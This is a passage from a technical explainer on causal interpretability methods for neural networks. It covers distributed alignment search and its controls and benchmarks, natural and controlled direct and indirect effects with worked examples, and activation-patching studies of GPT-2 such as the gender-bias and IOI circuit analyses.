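where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the learned boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 outside them. Each new coordinate is m<sub>i</sub> times the source's value plus 1 − m<sub>i</sub> times the base's. As training proceeds, β shrinks and the boundaries sharpen, until the method either swaps a coordinate completely or leaves it alone.

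The task was to say yes if an amount was within a stated price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly. Wu and colleagues compared four high-level models, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

| What the high-level model stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
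| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The two hypotheses in which Alpaca checks the limits scored higher than the other two. Swapping the results of these checks worked best around the tenth layer, shortly after the amount, and the results later appeared at the final token. All four high-level models always give the right answer, so they can't be used to predict which questions Alpaca will get wrong. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca did get wrong, the IIA for the high-level model with both limits fell to 71%.

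### Controls

The Alpaca experiment used rival high-level models as one control. If a wrong hypothesis scores as well as the favored one, the score supports neither. In the equality networks, a model that stores only the first object scored between 49% and 52% in the layer where a model that stores the two equalities scored 100%, which decisively favored the equalities. In BERT, a model that stores only the first sentence's distinctive word scored 96%, compared with 100% for one that stores the relation between the two sentences' distinctive words. The first-word model was partly right, since the subspace for the relation split into representations of the two words.

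A middling score can also come from a location that stores only part of the variable. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C". At one location, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, the group that fitted the hypothesis contained mostly inputs where "A and B" was false. The answer on these inputs is C, so a subspace that stored only C would appear to store the answer.

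Running DAS on a network with random weights tests how much of the score can come from the search rather than from anything the network learned. Geiger and colleagues did this with random networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot build new behavior from random structure. It also means that DAS has more accidental structure to exploit in wide layers, such as those in language models. In a randomly initialized version of Alpaca's base model, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. DAS had found a subspace that made both "yes" and "no" likely but did not distinguish between them, and it could do the same for "dog" and "give".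 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and argues for testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

The accidental subspace's IIA fell to 0% on all of Wu and colleagues' altered versions of the task and on a random network with a different seed. The IIA of the subspaces from the real Alpaca changed little. One that DAS had learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 94% on that range and 95% on the range 2.51 to 5.51. With irrelevant text before the instruction, or with "True" and "False" as the answers, the IIA for both limits was 83%, compared with 86% originally. All of these versions still required comparing prices, so the results show that the subspace doesn't depend on the wording, but they don't show whether it works on a different kind of problem.

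*Causal Drawbridges (2026)*, a study of how language models process syntax, uses a control similar to the random-label control for probes. For each intervention, it trains a second one on the same pairs with the labels flipped, and it repeats each training run with five seeds. If DAS can fit the flipped labels equally well, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

Subspace size matters because a large subspace carries more than the variable under test. Swapping the whole activation transfers everything the source has at that location. In the Alpaca runs that succeeded, each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the dimensions. A cautious study therefore reports results for several subspace sizes, models and prompt templates, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does.

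### How DAS compares with other methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate variables. It compared DAS with swapping the whole activation and with methods that learn which items to swap from a ready-made list of neurons, sparse autoencoder features, or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) later tested a random subspace of the same size as DAS's and a new method, PSI. The table gives the IIA for three variables in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

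| Method | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |
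| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 62 (62) | 26 (26) |
| PSI | 80 (91) | 64 (77) | 52 (64) |

DAS had the best average of the original methods in 19 of the benchmark's 20 comparisons. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised by DAS's lead, since only DAS builds its directions from the high-level model's labels, while the other methods use the labels only to choose from their lists of candidates.

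In half of the continent tests, the question is about another attribute of the city, such as its language, so swapping the continent should not change the answer. A subspace with no effect passes all of these tests, which is why the random subspace's 62% is the baseline for the continent column. DAS scores 13 points above that baseline, and autoencoder features score only 2 points above it.

The addition task tests whether the model computes a carried 1 as a separate step. In 17 + 25, adding the units digits carries a 1. Replacing that carry with the carry of 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS produced this kind of change about half the time in Llama and 31% of the time on average in Gemma-2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace captures.

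Some of the gaps between methods are smaller than the change in error when one method is rerun. On the IOI task, the benchmark measures the squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences, so lower is better. For the identity of the repeated name, the published error was 2.08 for DAS and 2.35 for selected neurons, but Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they reran DAS.

Later entries have raised the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added nonlinear functions to DAS's training and raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. It warns that such functions may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and calls for more controls. The method in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns features without labels, from the local geometry of the activations,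 and scores 3 to 16 points higher than autoencoder features and principal components on the city attributes.

### Training on the model's own answers

DAS requires an algorithm for the task, because the labels come from running that algorithm as the high-level model. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's final output. In PSI, the researcher instead lists the possible answers and states which of them a swap should produce.

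Suppose the variable to swap is the position of the correct option. The base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer "A", the fourth label in the base question. PSI takes the probabilities that the model gives to the source's four labels, rescales them to sum to 1, and trains the subspace so that the base's labels receive the same probabilities in the same order after the swap. This training doesn't require knowing which source option is correct. PSI uses the same swap formula as DAS.

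With equal training, DAS and PSI perform about the same. In one layer of Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 91.7% on the position variable and versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. Carefully matching sources to bases mattered little, since shuffling the pairs lowered the score by at most 1.3 points. Drawing the sources from a narrower set of prompts lowered it by 5.6 points.

The choice of label matters more when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma answered 80% correctly, and then swapped the subspaces' values between held-out questions. In 111 pairs, the model had answered the source question incorrectly. Swapping a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred that wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for one trained on the correct answers. On the benchmark, the subspace trained on the model's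 probabilities scored slightly lower, at 70.0% against 71.5%, because the benchmark excludes questions the model gets wrong and rewards correct answers. A researcher who wanted to forecast the model's mistakes would still do better with that subspace.

Muratore and Mathis also changed the option labels without retraining. When both questions used lowercase letters instead of capitals, interventions on the DAS and PSI subspaces moved the answer to the source's position every time. When only the source used digits, they succeeded on 92 to 96% of pairs. When only the base used digits, they succeeded on 45 to 49%, compared with about 33% without intervention. The model answers 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly. The subspace still encodes the position when the labels are digits, but the model must also be relying on something else to choose its answer.

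## What do natural and controlled direct effects measure?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through the representation under study and how much bypasses it. A mediator is a variable through which part of the effect passes. The method comes from epidemiology and statistics, where a mediator might be a side effect of a drug. In a neural network, it might be a neuron, an attention head or a subspace.

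### Four runs of a small network

Let X be the input, M the mediator and Y the output, and let M(x) be the value that the mediator takes on input x. All the natural effects come from one quantity,

Y(x, M(x′)),

which is the output on input x when the mediator has the value it would take on input x′. If x and x′ are the same, this is an ordinary run. If they differ, someone has to set the mediator by hand.

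Suppose the input X changes from 0 to 1, the mediator is M = X, and the output is Y = X + 2M + 3XM. The term X bypasses the mediator, 2M goes through it, and 3XM contributes only when X and M are both above zero. Setting X and M separately to 0 or 1 gives four possible runs.

| | Mediator value from input 0 | Mediator value from input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 6 |

The total effect (TE) is the difference between the two ordinary runs:

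TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 6 − 0 = 6.

A direct effect is what remains of this change when the mediator does not respond to the input. For the controlled direct effect (CDE), the researcher holds the mediator at a stated value m:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) = 1 + 3m.

The CDE is therefore 1 at M = 0 and 4 at M = 1. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this measure to a paper that Robins, an epidemiologist, published in 1986. For the natural direct effect (NDE), the mediator keeps whatever value it had under the original input:

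NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The NDE equals the CDE at M = 0 here only because M(0) = 0. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the difference with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin, the NDE is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The CDE with aspirin is not zero. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive, because the researcher sets the aspirin dose, and the natural effect descriptive, because the dose depends on the patient's own habits.

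An indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the route through it, but holding a variable fixed cannot block the direct route while leaving the indirect one open. Pearl's solution was to leave the input alone and change only the mediator, which gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

PIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 2 − 0 = 2.

The same change to the mediator has a larger effect when the input is already 1. This is the total indirect effect (TIE):

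TIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 6 − 1 = 5.

The gap between them is the interaction term (INT), the part of the effect that appears only when the mediator and the rest of the network change together:

INT = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3.

The total effect is then NDE + TIE = 1 + 5 = 6, or NDE + PIE + INT = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that subtracting a CDE from the total effect gives a quantity with no clear causal meaning when there is an interaction. In the example, the CDE at M = 2 is 7, so the subtraction would give an indirect effect of −1, although raising M increases the output at either input.

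VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, later divided the total effect into four parts, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out. They are the PIE, the INT, the CDE at a reference value that the researcher chooses, and the reference interaction, which corrects for the distance between that value and M(0). With a reference value of 1, the CDE is 4, the reference interaction is −3, and the other two parts are 3 and 2. The CDE and the reference interaction add up to the NDE, which is 1.

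### One name for two quantities

Authors use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl uses it for the PIE, which is 2 in the example. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) use it for the TIE, which is 5. The second paper takes its usage from VanderWeele. The word "pure" goes back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). The PIE and TIE are equal when INT is zero, as it is in any linear model, but in a nonlinear network two papers could correctly report different natural indirect effects for the same attention head.

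Reversing the comparison also changes how much of the effect is direct. If the input in the example goes from 1 to 0, the total effect is −6, but the NDE is now −4 and the TIE −2. The direct route therefore accounts for two thirds of the change, compared with a sixth when the input goes from 0 to 1. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, regard this as a paradox. In their extreme case, smoking more raises the risk of heart disease entirely through blood pressure, while smoking less lowers it entirely by other routes.

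They propose dividing the change into tiny steps, splitting each step into a direct and an indirect part, and adding up the parts. In the example, this gives a direct effect of 2.5 and an indirect effect of 3.5 in one direction, and -2.5 and -3.5 in the other. In effect, the method shares the interaction equally between the two routes. It works for a quantity such as cigarettes per day, which can change in tiny steps. It is less clear what the steps between the words "nurse" and "man" would be.

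### What a single ablation leaves open

Ablating M to 0 when X is 1 lowers the output from 6 to 1, a drop of 5. Two other networks would give the same drop, and all three give the same outputs on both ordinary runs.

| Network | Output at X = 0 | Output at X = 1 | Drop after ablating M at X = 1 | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X + 5M | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Y = X + 2M + 3XM | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
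| Y = X + 5XM | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The ablation measures the TIE but not how much of it is PIE and how much is INT. We need that split to predict the output when M is high for some other reason while X is 0. The output would be 5 in one network, 2 in another and 0 in the third. Only the remaining run, with input 0 and the mediator value from input 1, distinguishes the three networks.

Even this reading of the ablation works only because 0 happens to be the value M would have taken on the original input. If the researcher had replaced M with its average over the two inputs, 0.5, the output would have been 3.5 and the drop 2.5, which is neither the PIE nor the TIE. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" broadly, whether the replacement is a value from another input, an average or zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues are stricter, pointing out that mean ablation inserts an activation that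 no input produces and so defines no PIE or INT.

### Hard to measure in people, easy in a network

To find the NDE of Pearl's drug, a trial would have to give each patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without it. Nobody can observe that amount in a patient who is on the drug, and a randomized untreated group only shows how much aspirin other people take. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatment and control at different times, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The average CDE is easier to estimate because a trial can randomize both the drug and the aspirin.

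Zhou and Wodtke list the assumptions researchers need to estimate natural effects from data on people. The treatment, the mediator and the outcome must have no unmeasured common causes, and the treatment must not affect anything else that influences both the mediator and the outcome. A network would violate the second assumption almost everywhere, because the layers before M respond to the input and feed both M and the output.

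But nobody has to estimate these effects in a network from observational data. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that a researcher can run the same sentence through the same model under any intervention, which is impossible with a patient. Four runs are enough:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the output and M(0).
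2. Run it on the new input and record the output and M(1).
3. Run it on the original input with M set to M(1).
4. Run it on the new input with M set to M(0).

The differences between these outputs give the exact TE, NDE, PIE, TIE and INT for that pair of inputs. Computing the CDE at each additional value of M takes two more runs. It remains uncertain how well the chosen inputs represent others and whether M is a sensible choice of variable.

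### Patching in two directions

Interpretability researchers usually call steps 3 and 4 activation patching. They have a clean input, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted input and inserts the mediator's clean value. Noising runs the model on the clean input and inserts the corrupted value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two measure different effects. If the corrupted input is the starting point, then

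denoising: Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted)) = PIE,

noising: Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)) = TIE = PIE + INT.

In the worked example, denoising gives 2 and noising gives 5. A researcher who instead treats the clean input as the starting point would call the noising result a PIE and give it a minus sign, because the change is measured in the opposite direction. The experiment is identical, so researchers need to state which input is the starting point as well as which activation they replaced.

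The A OR B and A AND B networks from the discussion of ablation show how much the two directions can differ. Suppose the input switches A and B from 0 to 1 together, and A is the mediator.

| Network | TE | NDE | PIE (denoising) | TIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising misses A in the OR network, as the earlier ablation did. Denoising misses it in the AND network, because B is still off. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts Pearl and Mackenzie's medical version of the AND case. A drug activates a protein, and the two attack the disease together. Neither has any effect alone, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero although the drug works. Running both noising and denoising would reveal the interaction in either network, but would take one extra run per pair of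 inputs.

Patching a component also lets every later component respond to the change, so the PIE of an early attention head includes effects that pass through later heads. Pearl defines a path-specific effect to measure only the effect along chosen paths. To isolate the path from X through Z and W to the output, the researcher gives W the new value of Z and every other component that reads Z the old value.

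### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues were the first to use mediation analysis on language models, and Mueller and colleagues credit them with popularizing causal methods in interpretability. Vig and colleagues asked which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about occupations. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured each effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

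The mediators were neurons at the position of the occupation word. For the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave a neuron the value it takes for "man", which makes their natural indirect effect a PIE. For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations, each a single token in GPT-2, to get 2,873 examples. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version, compared with 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

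A second experiment used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. If the model links "she" to the nurse, it should favor "was caring". The edit changed "she" to "he", and the mediators were the attention weights that determine how much the pronoun draws on each earlier word. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One head attended directly to the occupation that fits the stereotype.

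The heads acted mostly independently. In all the versions of GPT-2 that Vig and colleagues tested, the sum of the heads' separate effects came within 12% of their joint effect. But in GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another.

Some of that amplification may come from the scale. If each of 100 neurons raised the ratio by 5% on its own, their effects would sum to 5. Together they would multiply the ratio by 1.05 a hundred times, an effect of about 130, even though no neuron changed another's 5% contribution. On a logarithmic scale, the same contributions would add up. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) switched to log odds ratios in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* so that the direct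 and indirect effects would sum to the total. An INT is therefore an interaction on a particular scale, and anyone claiming that two parts of a model work together needs to specify that scale.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the NDE and the PIE, which implies that INT was small. When they plotted the TIE against the PIE for every head and sentence, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00. The line explained 78% of the variance, so the TIE and PIE agreed less closely in single cases than on average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the small interaction to the mild edit, since swapping one pronoun changes the activations very little. They find much larger interactions when the prompts are less similar.

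These results replicated in two other models that, like GPT-2, predict text one word at a time. In BERT and related models, whether a few heads accounted for most of the effect depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

### Which effect answers which question?

Each effect answers a different question about a new situation. The values below are from the worked example.

| Question | Measure | Value |
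|---|---|---|
| How much will the output change if the input goes from 0 to 1 and nobody intervenes? | TE | 6 |
| How much will it change if a developer holds M at 0, or at 1? | CDE | 1, or 4 |
| How much will it change if M stops responding to the input? | NDE | 1 |
| What will happen on input 0 if a developer gives M its value from input 1? | PIE | 2 |
| How much of the output on input 1 will disappear if M reverts to its value from input 0? | TIE | 5 |

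Pearl's drug company wants to remove the side effect, so it needs the NDE to tell whether the drug will still work when patients take only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. A CDE at one aspirin dose would not answer this, since patients differ in how much they take.

The measures also differ in how well they survive a change of inputs. The CDE describes what the later computation does with the input once M has a stated value. The natural effects also depend on which values of M the inputs produce. Pearl shows that, when nothing else influences both M and the output, the NDE is an average of CDEs:

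NDE = Σ<sub>m</sub> CDE(m) × P(M(0) = m).

Suppose we run the network above on a new set of prompts. On 80% of them, some other phrase sets M to 1 even when X is 0. M is still 1 whenever X is 1, and the formula for Y is the same.

| Measure | Original prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CDE at M = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CDE at M = 1 | 4 | 4 |
| NDE | 1 | 3.4 |
| PIE | 2 | 0.4 |
| TIE | 5 | 1 |
| TE | 6 | 4.4 |

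The TIE has fallen by four fifths, although the model uses M exactly as before. Changing X now rarely changes M, so little of X's effect passes through it. A researcher who looked only at the TIE might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped relying on M.

The effects Vig and colleagues report also depend on the choice of inputs. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female occupations and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Changing every neuron at the occupation word reproduces the total effect, so the PIE of all the neurons together differs just as much, even though the weights are the same. In the pronoun experiment, they excluded sentences with a negative total effect and those in the bottom quarter of the positive ones. The average effect was 0.25 on the remaining sentences and 0.12 on the full set, so using the first figure to predict the model's behavior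 on unselected sentences would overestimate the effect by about a factor of two.

One reason Pearl gives for studying direct effects is their stability. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely women in a population are to become pregnant, while its direct effect reflects a biological relationship that should hold across populations. If the pill acted differently in pregnant women, however, the direct effect would carry over only if it were specified separately for pregnant and non-pregnant women, which makes it a controlled direct effect (CDE).

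The average CDE can also change under distribution shift, because it fixes M but not everything else in the prompt. If the later layers multiply X by some third variable, the average CDE will change whenever that variable becomes more common. Choosing which values of M to test is also harder in a real network. The example has one mediator with two values, but a real activation has a vast number, and a CDE at an arbitrary one may describe a state that the network never enters.

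A reasonable compromise is to measure the CDE at values of M that real inputs produce, then average the results, weighting each by how often that value should occur where the forecast will apply. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) calls this average a standardized direct effect. The NDE is the special case in which the weights come from the original condition.

Even a correct effect size can predict a model's answers poorly. Ban and colleagues tested whether models distinguish "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which leaves open whether Mia pushed one alone. Five of their six models accepted the inference for every sentence of both kinds, and the sixth did so for all but about one. Yet in the larger models, and those with a larger vocabulary, changing the wording to the second kind raised the odds of rejecting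 the inference. To predict an answer, a researcher needs to know the starting output and the point at which the answer flips, as well as the effect.

### The same swap with a prediction attached

An interchange intervention with input 0 as the base and input 1 as the source is the run Y(0, M(1)), which denoising also uses. Mediation analysis records how far the output moved from the base, which is a PIE of 2, but does not compare the output with a prediction. If the hypothesis is that Y = X + 5M, it gives the right output on both ordinary inputs and when the researcher puts M(0) into the run on input 1. But when M(1) is put into the run on input 0, the hypothesis predicts 5 and the network outputs 2, so the hypothesis fails. The PIE alone would have shown only that M affects the output.

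Averaging can make the difference larger. If a swap raises the output by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average PIE is zero, even though M affects every output. A high-level model that predicts the direction for each input would pass the interchange intervention test on all of them. Interchange interventions can also pair two unrelated prompts, while a mediation study compares two versions of the same prompt. However, interchange intervention accuracy counts only matches, so it doesn't record the size of each effect, which is needed to forecast probabilities.

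The CDE also has a counterpart in causal abstraction, where the researcher sets a high-level variable M to a chosen value and sets the network's representation to an activation that stands for that value. Many activations may stand for the same value, and an exact abstraction requires all of them to lead to the same high-level output. If two activations that both stand for M = 1 give CDEs different enough to change that output, knowing that M is 1 is not enough to predict what the network will do.

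## What happens to these effects when the later layers are nonlinear?

In the network Y = X + 2M + 3XM, the interaction term (INT) came from the product 3XM. A transformer's later layers create interactions without anyone specifying such a product. They apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the mediator's output and the outputs of all other components, and a nonlinear function of a sum can't be split into a separate part for each term.

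### Two routes into the same sum

Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past it. For an attention head, the bypass is the incoming stream and the other heads in the same layer. For an MLP, it is the stream the MLP reads from. A researcher therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing another component.

Suppose that changing the input from corrupted to clean makes the mediator and its bypass each add 1 to a number z, which starts at 0. The table gives the output for four versions of the later layers.

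| Output of the later layers | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | PIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3z | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| z² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z, capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The amount by which z exceeds 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the first step, from 0 to 1, and the total indirect effect (TIE) is the second, from 1 to 2. The capped version is the A OR B network again, and the last version is A AND B. In a real transformer, the nonlinearity comes from the attention weights, the activation functions in the MLPs, and layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it.

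### The curvature formula

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the size of INT from this picture. Let δ<sub>M</sub> be the change in the mediator's output when the input goes from corrupted to clean, δ<sub>B</sub> the change in its bypass, and Ψ the function that the later layers compute from the stream. The four runs of a mediation analysis place the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ<sub>M</sub> and δ<sub>B</sub>. The PIE is the change in Ψ along one δ<sub>M</sub> side, where the bypass is corrupted, and the TIE is the change along the opposite side, where the bypass is clean. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ along δ<sub>M</sub> changes on the way across. Second derivatives measure that change in slope, and integrating them over the parallelogram gives

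INT = δ<sub>M</sub>ᵀ H̄ δ<sub>B</sub>,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. For z², the second derivative is 2 and both changes are 1, so INT is 2, as in the table. A bound follows:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ<sub>M</sub>‖ × ‖δ<sub>B</sub>‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram).

Halving both changes therefore cuts the bound to a quarter or less. It is impractical to find the largest curvature in a big model, but the bound still shows which quantities limit INT, and the four runs give INT exactly. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

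INT is zero if the change of input leaves the mediator or its bypass unchanged, or if their effects on the output simply add. Effects add whenever Ψ is linear plus a constant over the parallelogram, even if it curves elsewhere. This is common in transformers that a compiler builds from a known program, because the compiler stores each variable in its own subspace. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was below 0.00001 for every mediator and pair of inputs. Researchers use these models to grade methods for finding circuits, so a method can score well on them without having to deal with interactions. (All of this concerns how later layers read the stream. Whether a network can store a variable in a nonlinear form is a separate question.)

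### How far the two rankings diverge

A common way to find a circuit is to score each attention head separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. If INT is large, the choice between TIE and PIE changes which heads are kept. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each measure and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order.

| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
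|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The prompts of Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | A year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
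| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | A year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model continues a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. The corruption changes only two digits, so you can't tell from the number of edited words whether INT will be small.

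### Three kinds of head in the IOI circuit

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fall into seven groups. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next position. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the name movers' attention to John. The name movers then copy the name they attend to, which is usually Mary. Negative name movers also attend to names but make those names less likely to be the output, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers take over some of the copying when the name movers are removed.

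Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table shows one head from each group, with effects in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group (number of heads) | Example | PIE | INT | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | L4H11 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
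| Duplicate-token (3) | L3H0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Induction (4) | L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| S-inhibition (4) | L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Name mover (3) | L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Backup name mover (8) | L10H10 | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| Negative name mover (2) | L10H7 | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

The name movers and most of the backups have a negative INT, a pattern the paper calls backup compensation. Inserting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing that output from a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so L9H9 ranks first by PIE but twelfth by TIE. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second by PIE but 142nd of 144 by TIE, because removing its output from a clean run raises the logit difference. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and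 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by TIE.

Context-dependent heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. They include the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, and to a lesser extent the S-inhibition heads. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so a signal that marks the repeated name has little to act on there. L8H6 ranks 133rd by PIE and first by TIE.

Harmful heads have a negative PIE and a positive INT. The two negative name movers push toward the wrong name, and the rest of the model offsets part of this effect in a clean run.

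Neither ranking recovers the whole mechanism. The top 26 heads by TIE include all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, but L9H6, which copies the answer, ranks near the bottom. The top 26 by PIE include the name movers but only one of those nine heads. The rankings can also agree closely and still be incomplete. When the corruption only swaps the two names, the correlation is 0.919, but all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 by TIE. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so the comparison hardly tests the heads that detect repetition.

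### What happens when several heads change together

Suppose a researcher ablates two heads, A and B, by giving them their corrupted values in a clean run. The joint effect is

effect of ablating A and B = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT is the cross-interaction between the two heads. It is positive if the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. In the A OR B network, each TIE is 0 and the joint loss is 1, so xINT is 1, although each part's INT with its bypass is −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for a larger set, the joint effect is the sum of the separate TIEs plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have more than 67 million such subsets.

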